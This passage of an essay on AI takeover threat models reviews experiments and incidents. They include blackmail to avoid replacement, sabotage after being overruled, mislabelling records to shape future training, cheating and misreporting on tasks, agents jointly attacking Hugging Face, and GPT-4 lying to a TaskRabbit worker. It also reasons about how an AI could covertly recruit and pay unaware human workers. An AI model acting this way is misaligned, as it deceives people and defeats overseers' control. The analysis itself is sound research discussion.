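GPT-4.1 acted much as step 4 predicts: it resisted replacement when the successor would abandon its goal, and never when there was no goal to protect. Claude Opus 4's behavior fits the theory less well. An agent that cares only about its goal has no reason to resist a better successor with the same priorities, yet Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs with such a successor. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they doubted the successor had the same priorities. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, or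 made up a rule that permitted it.

Anthropic also gave Opus 4 eight different goals, including pairs of opposites, and the model leaked the blueprints at least occasionally under all of them. The rate ranged from 2% when the goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when it was to protect individual autonomy. This lends some support to the idea that different goals lead to the same means, although leaking a document gives the model no power.

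The scenario was also highly artificial. Anthropic rewrote it repeatedly to make harmful behaviour more likely. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach. The researchers admitted that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). This made the best harmless option (c in the earlier calculation) worth almost nothing, so the experiment mostly measured inhibition (i). Inhibition was weak, as even an explicit order not to use personal affairs as leverage only cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. But the experiment doesn't show how often a real assistant would face such a choice.

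At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder one that has occurred since. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted, and the agent published an article attacking him to make him reverse the decision.

### Why newer models pass

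Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour came from the text the models first learnt from, and that its safety training, then mostly ordinary chats, had failed to remove it. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes Anthropic more bluntly blaming "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving".

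The remedies fit that explanation. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in very similar situations reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but adding ethical reasoning to the same examples reduced it to 3%. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents about its intended character and on stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of this material concerned the test scenario.

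If training on stories can remove most of the behaviour, the behaviour may have come from stories rather than from a calculation about what a goal requires. However, the training may instead have strengthened the models' inhibitions without changing the incentive. A result of zero in this test is consistent with both explanations.

It is also compatible with models recognizing the test. In its report on Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results for this family of scenarios because the model so often remarked that it was in a test that the company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in a real emergency. In 2025, Anthropic had already asked Opus 4 to decide whether the situation was real before acting. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was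 a test.

### Sabotage and self-protection in 2026

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in newer models from six developers. In one scenario, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and its superiors had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid any interference in 200 runs, though each openly blocked or changed the work without permission at least twice.

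Another of their experiments relates more closely to an item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's goals unchanged. A model read a record of a second model refusing an order on ethical grounds, then had to label the second model compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was always "non-compliant", but the model was told that records with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, its error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

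Because the records and the correct answer stayed the same, confusion about the task can't explain the difference. The models changed their answers depending on how those answers would affect later models. By the earlier calculation, small acts of this kind are attractive when an AI has little to lose, as these models did. When the researchers let the models decline to answer, Mythos Preview mostly did, and its error rate dropped to 4.4%. Models from other companies showed much less of the effect, but the researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the comparison between companies means little.

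An easier method is to score what models write. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* uses a test called InstrumentalEval, which has six groups of tasks based on the classic lists of shared subgoals. A language model acts as judge and scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it displays such a subgoal. The "instrumental rate" is the share of answers that score above 0.5. The paper also checks how often two judges agree, since otherwise a high rate might only reflect the choice of judge. Even a reliable rate would be limited evidence, because a model that writes a plan to avoid shutdown might never carry it out.

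### Cheating at ordinary tasks

Researchers have much more data on cheating, which they call reward hacking when an agent gets a good score without properly doing the job. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

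Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Britain's AI Security Institute studied cheating in its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, counting any action that broke the rules or went outside the task as cheating. All five models cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, though the institute had not prompted them to. The institute attributed the behaviour largely to how developers train their models, and warned that it need not involve a humanlike intent to deceive, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating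 cheated* reports that when the institute asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks in *Every Model Cheats*. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. For four of the models, however, stricter instructions led to more cheating.

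Agents also pick up cheating from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models, and registered the plans in advance. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new task, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

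Most of this is evidence for step 3 (mismatch), because the agents aim for a high score, while their makers wanted the work done. It is relevant to step 4 when an agent tries to reach that score by obtaining access or help that nobody gave it.

The most serious case so far came in July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI test agents that were supposed to work separately organised themselves, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents were trying to get the test's scoring system to accept their cheating. The incident shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale to pursue a test score without anyone planning it.

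The Hugging Face attack doesn't show that the agents wanted lasting power. Axios reports that some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others, which fits a shared goal better than an urge to survive. But agents with only a few days' work to do had little use for lasting power, so we can't infer from the attack what agents with longer tasks would do. An investigator called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

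Reports from everyday use are mostly less dramatic. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. About 43% concern overeagerness, 6.6% unauthorized access, and 0.7% agents modifying themselves. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people tend to post about what annoys or alarms them, so the percentages don't measure how often agents misbehave. Still, if agents often tried to entrench themselves in ways users could see, one would expect more than 24 complaints of self-modification.

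### Are researchers reading too much into this?

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (July 2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared this kind of work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They recount that a chimpanzee called Washoe delighted her trainers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had been giving away the right signs without knowing it.

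Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They object that the research relies on striking anecdotes, lacks control conditions and a theory of what would count as evidence, and often describes models as if they had human beliefs and desires. They want better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

In shutdown tests, researchers told models to solve a series of maths problems and then, midway, to let themselves be shut down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command. Summerfield and colleagues point out that many such tests give a model two conflicting instructions, and that researchers then treat its wavering as resistance. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another was better might waver in the same way without causing alarm. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's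 o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games in a chess experiment. But they object that the experimenters also counted unexpected moves as hacking, when such moves may just be bad ones.

Their objection about role-play is harder to answer. A language model can take on many characters, and the blackmail scenario resembles the opening of a thriller, so the model may have been playing a villain, which wouldn't show that it is willing to blackmail anyone in earnest. Anthropic's own explanation, that the models had absorbed stories about evil machines, is largely consistent with this objection.

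Several of the experiments above avoid the other faults. Anthropic's test had a control condition, Vaid registered the experiments in advance, and Lynch and colleagues changed only the stated consequence of a label. Role-play could still explain some of these results, because a model playing a principled AI might protect its principles just as a model with principles would. For safety, though, the difference matters only if the model drops the role when the work is real, since a model playing a saboteur with access to a real system still does damage.

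In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to the whole vocabulary. An agent, he explains, is a fairly ordinary program running in a loop. It prompts a language model for the next step, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats. Newport thinks it borders on research malpractice to quote a model's written reasoning as proof of malicious intent. That text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, and it may repeat science fiction clichés.

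He first described the agents in the Hugging Face incident as a few programs delegating parts of their work. He corrected this on 1 September 2026, after learning that many hundreds had been running independently. He also noted that the underlying model had reportedly been tuned to cooperate, which makes the messages between agents less surprising.

Even if Newport describes the machinery accurately, that doesn't refute step 4, because we could still predict what a loop around a language model will do by treating it as a planner, and Carlsmith's sense of "goal" requires only that. One of Newport's readers similarly pointed out that supposing the agents "believed" someone would check how they got their answers helps explain much of what they did. Newport's criticism weakens claims based on what models write more than it weakens counts of what they do. He also argues that companies could build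 safer systems by keeping a person in the conversation, which is an objection to step 2 (goals).

Both readings are less certain because models sometimes suspect they are being tested. Opus 4 behaved better when it said it was in a test, which suggests that tests understate the problem. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose sabotage was the worst, also suspected a test most often, in 12 of 20 runs, so it may have been playing along with a scenario it thought was fictional.

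### What result would separate the readings

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving agents long, dull jobs that they couldn't distinguish from real work, with an opportunity along the way to gain extra access or make themselves harder to switch off. The researchers would vary the wording of the story, the value of the best harmless option, the chance of success, and whether the agent's score was already safe.

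If the agents are playing a role, their behaviour should depend on the wording and mostly disappear when the story is bland, such as one about choosing desserts. If they are trying to get a high score, they should stop seeking access once that score is secure. The strong form of step 4 predicts that they would keep gathering access even then, across unrelated tasks and in plain settings, and would do so more often when it was more likely to work. None of the experiments above combines these conditions.

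A result of that last kind would be strong evidence for step 4 and hard to explain as role-play. Not finding one would be weaker evidence against step 4, because the agents might have seen little chance of success.

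## How could software without a body get physical work done?

The blackmail, sabotage and cheating in those experiments all took place on computers. To move anything in the physical world, an AI agent needs either robots or people, and in 2026 people are much easier to get. Step 5 (human hands) therefore depends partly on whether an agent can find, instruct, pay and supervise workers. The next section covers whether those workers would carry out orders that harmed them.

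An employer needs money, a legal identity to sign and pay with, and ways to recruit workers, instruct them and check their work. AI agents can now meet each of these needs to some extent, but they handle some of them badly and always rely on someone else's legal identity.

In the best-known early case, testers working with OpenAI in 2023 had its model GPT-4 ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve one of the picture puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

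Agents have since begun running whole shops. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a boutique called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, and gave the debit card to an agent called Luna, which then ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They told it to turn a profit. Luna chose the stock and found painters and contractors. It also hired staff, because it couldn't open the door, fill a shelf or stop a shoplifter. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* introduces the shop with the question, often asked by sceptics, of how AI systems could take over the world if they are just chatbots.

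### Money and a legal identity

An agent can spend money once someone gives it access to an account. The agent Luna, for example, bought far too many scented candles. It also bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

By the autumn, companies were selling agents that handle money for ordinary businesses. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *Aion Launches AI Agent for Business Finance, Banking, Payments, Cards & Credit* that the finance company Aion released an agent in November that pays bills, follows up on invoices and prepares reports for closing the accounts. IT Business Net's *Freehand Launches Freehand Pay, Expanding AI Teams from Invoice Audit to Payment* (2026), a company announcement, describes software that audits, approves and pays invoices.

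These products differ in how much they leave to people. AI AdValorem's *The AI Finance Desk* (2026), a guide for small businesses, explains that Aion's agent prepares each payment, but someone with approval rights has to sign in to release the money. Typing "yes" in a chat isn't enough. Freehand's announcement lists approval among the tasks its software does. A busy owner who approves forty payments a day without reading them would probably notice little difference between the two.

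Agents have more trouble earning money than spending it. Andon Market lost about $13,000 in its first weeks. Luna calculated that the store needed to take in about $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. The store never came close to making a profit. By August its balance had fallen to $61,200, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. An SFGate reporter visited in September and found no other customers. The reporter noted that revenue lagged far behind the cost of running the AI, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

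Needing money is less of an obstacle for an agent that already controls some. An agent that had escaped from its owners would need to earn or steal everything it spent, but the shipping agent in the earlier example would not, because the company had already put it in charge of a payroll.

The agent also needs a legal identity to sign a lease or be the employer named in a contract, and software doesn't have one. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* recounts that Luna told a reporter it had signed the shop's lease, but Andon Labs had signed it. Andon Labs also obtained the permits and legally employs everyone who works there. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employees have guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. When Luna cancels a shift without warning, Andon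 Labs' staff work out what to pay the person who expected to work it.

An agent without a cooperative company behind it would need a person to lend it their name. This is plausible, since some people already accept a fee to be listed as directors of businesses they don't run. But at least one person would then know that something odd was going on and have the legal power to end it.

### Finding workers

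Luna advertised its jobs online and held the interviews over Google Meet. According to RetailWire, the interviews lasted five to fifteen minutes, Luna did most of the talking, and it offered jobs to about half of the applicants. It didn't tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, on the grounds that saying so would confuse people and put off good candidates. It offered one applicant, Felix Johnson, $21 an hour, and he negotiated it up to $24. Two other workers got $22, and Luna attributed the difference to Johnson's experience.

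It mistakenly tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, apparently while working through a list of countries in a menu, and it forgot to schedule any staff for opening day. It still had three employees within a few weeks.

Andon Labs ran a similar test in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona manages a café. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Mona received a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, an agent posted the advertisement, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers. The café later passed a Swedish labour inspection.

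The agents were much worse at turning people down. In August Luna needed to replace a worker it had dismissed, and it picked an applicant who had missed the first interview. Andon Labs then replayed the decision 21 times with various AI models. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the models recommended hiring the applicant every time and took a long list of short jobs as a sign of broad experience. After Andon Labs reminded them how the previous employee had behaved, 18 of the 21 wanted to check references first. Luna couldn't reach any of the referees, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and recommended hiring again. The applicant was turned down only because Andon Labs insisted on at least one reference.

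AI agents can also recruit people without interviewing them. RentAHuman, a website where agents can hire people for physical errands, had more than 500,000 sign-ups by February 2026 but only about 11,000 job advertisements, or roughly 45 people for each job. Signing up is free, and many of those people were probably only curious. Observers also doubted how many of the advertised jobs anyone had completed. Still, this kind of work seems to be held back by a lack of errands that agents, or the people who run them, want to pay for, not by a shortage of willing people.

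### Giving instructions and checking the work

Luna talks to its staff on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and watches the shop through security cameras and photographs. Its messages reach people reliably but often make no sense. In photographs of the floor, it repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. The clerk also sometimes ignored orders to check something in the back room, because going there would have left the shop floor unattended.

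Mona had similar trouble in Stockholm. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to a passage from Andon Labs quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). When the staff pointed this out, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

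Human workers supply common sense as well as physical labor. This makes an AI manager more effective than it would be with robots that did exactly as they were told, because people can refuse instructions that make no sense. But workers have to understand what they are doing to use that judgment, which would make it harder for an AI to keep its purpose secret.

Luna did worst at checking the work, as its first dismissal of an employee showed. The employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's handbook required a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and allowed dismissal if they continued. But the handbook was no longer in Luna's memory, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. When the same employee asked to go out for snacks with the company card, Luna agreed, then withdrew its permission,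 but the employee bought them anyway (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*).

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules. Luna found them and proposed a verbal warning. It reviewed the full history and recommended dismissal only after a researcher pointed out that the employee had already received written warnings. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, though headlines presented this as the first time an AI had fired a person.

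Andon Labs also gave the case to seven models, three times each. Four of them recommended dismissal every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. More capable models were generally firmer, which suggests some of Luna's leniency will disappear as models improve. But Andon Labs gave the models the facts, so the test didn't show whether they would have noticed the problem on their own, as Luna had failed to do. In an earlier review, Andon Labs found that Luna and Mona had approved all 26 requests for leave and had given no warning for 27 unexplained late arrivals.

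An agent's own records can also be wrong. Andon Labs had an agent called Vendo buy supplies for a Fortune conference held in early June, while about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trip it up. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But it lost track of the orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything in a rush the night before the event. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that such agents are good at one task but become overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

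A post written in Luna's voice, *On Running a Real Business*, is also more flattering than the news coverage. After 13 days, it listed growing revenue, a book club and relationships with local artists. According to Johnson, he helped start the programme to show local artists' work, with Luna's approval.

### From a vending machine to a shop

In Project Vend, a predecessor to Luna, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a vending machine in Anthropic's office. A later version at the Wall Street Journal gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish, and the business went bankrupt after reporters persuaded the agent to hand out all its stock for free. Anthropic concluded that its agents needed substantial human support even with better tools.

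Petersson was more enthusiastic by June 2026. He told Fortune that he didn't think people could do much better than AI at running a vending machine, and guessed that AI was about two years from being able to run a company like Walmart and five from running health care. He has a financial interest in that forecast, since his company sells tests of such agents and in September invited others to join a waiting list for Pion, the system that runs its shops. His explanation of what makes a business hard to run is more useful than his dates. A vending machine is simple, while a café involves contractors, baristas and city regulators, any of whom can do something the agent didn't expect.

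By that standard, an agent that wants human workers should find single errands easiest to buy. The agent can use a photograph to check that a parcel arrived, and it needn't remember anything about the courier the following week. But running a lasting organisation requires the abilities that Luna lacked, such as noticing a pattern over two months and acting on it without a reminder.

### Software that already manages people

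Less intelligent software has directed people for years. Ride-hailing and delivery apps assign jobs to very large numbers of drivers, set their pay, track their location, collect customer ratings, and can suspend drivers whose ratings fall too low. The apps do this without understanding anything about the drivers or the parcels.

An AI agent could use a system like that without building one. It could order a delivery through an app like any other customer, and the app would find the courier, set the price and confirm the arrival. The app is limited by its human-written rules, which cover only one kind of work. Luna wrote its own handbook and could in principle take on any kind of work, but it was far less reliable than the apps.

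In offices, employers have more quietly begun to use software in personnel decisions. Some managers ask chatbots whether to dismiss someone, and Fortune (2025) found that few companies had given them coherent training or guidelines. Many firms also use software to screen job applicants. *From Hire to Fire*, an article on the law of AI in the workplace, describes a man over forty who applied for more than a hundred jobs through systems run by Workday and was rejected each time. He sued, alleging discrimination, and a court allowed the claim to go ahead on behalf of applicants across the United States.

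The lawsuit is against a company, because nobody can sue a program. Legislators have also tried to keep a person responsible. A California bill introduced in 2025, nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses" Act, proposed requiring human oversight of decisions to promote, demote, discipline or fire workers, according to Fortune (2025). Such rules would make an AI manager's authority easier to withdraw if the person overseeing it had the time and courage to disagree with it.

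People can also push back without a law. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research on ClueBot, a program that reverses vandalism on Wikipedia and caught about 70% of it at the time. ClueBot could overrule Wikipedia's volunteer editors. They objected during the approval process, and its developers refined its rules, limited its authority and gave people a formal way to challenge its judgements. A courier who needs the income to pay rent has less room to negotiate than these volunteers, who have a long tradition of arguing in public about procedure.

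### Why companies might want AI managers

The economic argument for step 5 is that AI management will become much better than Luna's, and then so profitable that AI will come to direct most physical work without any agent having to arrange it. If it didn't improve, companies would have no reason to adopt it.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide rapid industrial growth into stages, starting with AI-directed human labour. They estimate that this labour could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robot factories come later, because robots take time to build and someone has to build the first ones. Meanwhile, billions of people can already do skilled manual work. Once AI makes expert thinking abundant, it can design better products and production lines, keep supplies moving, and tell each worker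 what to do next.

Invented numbers can illustrate what a tenfold increase in physical output would require. Suppose that 40 of every 100 workers do physical work today. If AI takes over the desk jobs and all 100 move to physical work, the physical workforce becomes 2.5 times as large, so output per worker must rise fourfold. If workers now lose half of the day to waiting, searching for parts and redoing mistakes, perfect instructions could at most double what each produces. Together, the larger workforce and better instructions would increase output at most fivefold. The remaining doubling would have to come from better tools and machines, which people would also have to make.

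The estimate also depends on how much of a skill an AI can pass on in words. An accountant wearing a helmet camera and an earpiece could perhaps replace a pump on the first day by following the AI's directions, but plastering a ceiling takes practice that instructions can't replace. The AI also has to recognize what the camera shows. If it can't tell an electrical cover from a coaster, it isn't ready to direct a plumber or a surgeon. Such mistakes are likely to become less common as models get better at interpreting images, but the need for practice will remain.

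Carl Shulman, a researcher who has discussed the economics of advanced AI in several interviews, suggests that if AI systems become better and cheaper than people at thinking while robots lag behind, people's physical work may become worth more than their mental work. Engineers today are paid mostly for what they know. In Shulman's scenario, AI would provide that knowledge at almost no cost, and employers would pay for someone to do the physical work, such as turning a valve.

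Andon Labs expects something similar. Its co-founder Axel Backlund told Bloomberg that big companies might end up with "a thin layer of executives and then just AI managing people". Today, a worker might find it strange if a program ordered them to collect a crate from a warehouse. If half of all workers took such orders every day, nobody would have reason to question one from a misaligned agent. The economic argument therefore supports step 5 without assuming that anyone is tricked. It supports gradual disempowerment at least as well, since the companies themselves would be handing over management to AI.

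### How far hiring is from control

Andon Market is far from being able to take over a city. Its budget of $100,000, spent entirely on wages at $24 an hour, would pay for about 4,200 hours of work, or two full-time employees for a year. Two employees would be too few, and they would presumably resign if their manager asked them to help with a takeover.

Luna's authority also comes from Andon Labs. Its employees do what it asks partly because the company backs it and pays them. If Andon Labs switched Luna off, they would still get their wages, and the shop might run more smoothly. One clerk told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. Another worker told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his manager was "a damn near non-entity". In the shipping example, the technicians couldn't disconnect the agent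 without losing their income. Andon Labs deliberately set up Andon Market so that nobody there is in that position.

The experiment may overstate what Luna can do. According to Ynetnews, Andon Labs intervenes only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. But Andon Labs also reminded Luna of its own handbook, corrected its reading of an employee's record and blocked a bad appointment. An agent acting in secret would have no such help, and its plot might not survive mistakes that a shop can recover from, such as a muddled schedule that closes it for three days or a delivery of 120 eggs to the wrong address.

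However, a bad manager can still get a lot done with enough workers if no single one matters much. An agent that ran ten thousand copies of itself, each paying someone to run one small, lawful errand, could tolerate many failures. None of the workers would need to trust it, remember it or know about the others. No one has tested how much physical work an agent could coordinate this way. Andon Labs' experiments don't address this because they involve only a handful of employees, who all know who their boss is.

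## Why would people follow an AI's orders against their own interests?

Luna's staff had fair wages, lawful work and contracts backed by a human company, so following its orders hardly went against their interests. But Step 5 (human hands) requires people to keep working for a misaligned agent even though the outcome will be bad for them, they vastly outnumber it, and it can't use physical force on anyone.

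Human rulers raise the same puzzle. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that nothing is more surprising than how easily the few govern the many. He argued that because the governed always have more force than their governors, rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was true even of tyrants, since a Roman emperor could drive his harmless subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards by their opinions.

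Hume also considered the more obvious explanations, that people obey for reward, out of fear or out of affection. He called all three secondary, because nobody hopes for a ruler's favours or fears his anger unless the ruler already has some authority. A tyrant can overpower only a few people with his own strength. The rest of his power, Hume wrote, depends on our own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others".

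### Obeying because others will

Game theorists have since worked out how a presumed opinion can keep a ruler in power. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, the economist Roger Myerson imagines a group of strangers with name tags who each write down one player's name. If they all write the same name, each gets $100 and the person they named gets $200. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Just before they write, someone walks in and puts a crown on one player's head. The crown doesn't change the payments, but everyone can see it and guess that the others will write that player's name. Each player then does best by writing that name too, even if they wanted the $200 for themselves.

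*Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) defines authority similarly, as the ability to influence what others do by what one says. One of its examples is an elderly Mafia don who orders a subordinate to murder an informer. The subordinate doesn't want to, and the don is too frail to hurt him. The subordinate obeys because he expects the don's other men to kill him if he refuses, and each of them fears the same from the others.

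A ruler like that hardly needs a body, because the guards enforce the orders on one another. Suppose that obeying an order causes a guard 3 units of trouble, and that refusing causes 10 units multiplied by the share of the other guards who would enforce the order. The guard is then better off obeying if more than 30% of the others would enforce it, and better off refusing if fewer would. The same guards, with the same dislike of the ruler, can therefore settle into general obedience or general refusal, and once they all obey, none of them gains by being the first to stop. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats holding officials to their limits as a coordination problem of this kind among citizens. The calculation is the same whether the orders come from a person, a committee or a program.

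The crown in Myerson's game wouldn't matter if each player instead earned $100 every time anyone wrote that player's name, because they would all write their own names. So an AI couldn't rely on expectations to make people do something that each of them would refuse to do even if everyone else was doing it. It would also need a sign of authority that people already recognize, since a crown means nothing in a culture where leaders carry a staff. In the shipping example, the board provided such a sign by putting the agent in charge of the company, but a program that had escaped to a rented server wouldn't have one.

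Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, tested whether people give an AI this kind of authority. They showed each of 977 Americans 20 coins, worth ten cents each, which disappeared one per second. Participants could stop the countdown at any time and keep what was left, but the rule was to wait until a sign on the screen changed, which cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it did no harm to others. Among participants who read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% of those who read that another user of the survey website had chosen it. People were more willing to comply if they believed that others complied or would disapprove of a violation. But the stakes were tiny, and everyone knew that researchers were running the task, so some of ChatGPT's authority may have come from them.

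An agent that already holds a recognized position could rely on such expectations. One that doesn't would have to start with other motives.

### Pay

The AI-run shops and errand websites show that people will work for an AI for ordinary wages. Pay can also lead people to act against their own interests without any deception. Suppose a takeover requires 10,000 errands, each errand adds one chance in 100,000 of success, and a takeover would cost every worker the equivalent of $100,000. Each errand then costs the worker who does it an expected $1 and pays $24. Workers who care only about themselves will accept, even if they know the whole plan. If 10,000 workers each do one errand, they create a 10% chance of a takeover, an expected loss of $10,000 for each of them.

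Most people also care about others and would presumably refuse the work if they knew its purpose. Pay therefore works better when they don't know the purpose or don't think about it.

Small payments are more useful to an AI than big promises. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models how leaders recruit supporters. In the model, a leader who answers to nobody can credibly recruit only limited support, because once he has won he will be tempted not to pay what he owes. He does better by organizing his supporters into a court that could bring him down. An AI could avoid this problem by paying for each errand in advance. But to credibly promise its helpers a share in a conquered world, it would have to leave them able to overthrow it, which conflicts with step 7 (lasting control).

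Paid helpers also cheat. In The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, Adam Elkus objects that takeover stories treat human greed and foolishness as helping the machine but never hindering it. He cites Uber and Lyft drivers who colluded to make the companies' software raise fares. He also argues that Vladimir Putin, who was isolated, decided to invade Ukraine by relying on people who told him what he wanted to hear. An AI without a body would also depend on people's reports. This objection is strongest for complicated work, where a lie is hard to detect, and weaker for an errand that a photograph can confirm.

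Some people will commit serious crimes for an employer they have never seen. Since 2022, European investigators have traced arson and vandalism in several countries to people recruited online by Russian intelligence services or their intermediaries. Researchers describe many of the recruits as amateurs who needed money, some of whom didn't know who they were working for. In July 2025, a London jury convicted three men over a fire at a warehouse that held goods for Ukraine. The organizer, who had pleaded guilty, had used a messaging app to communicate with people linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization.

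An AI could presumably find recruits of the same kind. But police have caught many of these people, often soon after the crime. The share who are caught is unknown, because researchers learn about such cases mainly from arrests and trials. A state can keep going after losing recruits because it is safe from the police itself. An AI in hiding would risk more, since each arrest gives investigators a phone and payment records to trace.

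### Not knowing what the work is for

During the Second World War, the United States built a town at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to produce enriched uranium for the atomic bomb. Tens of thousands of people worked there, and most of them learnt what they had been making only when the bomb fell on Hiroshima in August 1945. Many of the operators were young women who watched meters and turned dials to keep the needles in the right range. They did this well without knowing that the machines they controlled were separating uranium.

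Oak Ridge shows that people can complete a huge, highly technical project without most of them understanding it. Each task looked harmless, but together they produced a weapon. The TaskRabbit worker who helped GPT-4 is a much smaller example of the same ignorance.

However, the workers at Oak Ridge knew they were working for their own government, which was at war, and most of them wanted it to win. The government also had fences, guards, badges and the cooperation of the press to keep the project secret. A company that suddenly needed that much secrecy would attract attention.

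The people who planned the Manhattan Project had to understand it, and some of them leaked its secrets. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs from the Los Alamos laboratory to the Soviet Union. An AI would have an advantage over a wartime government because it could do the planning itself and might not need any human to know the whole plan.

### Persuasion

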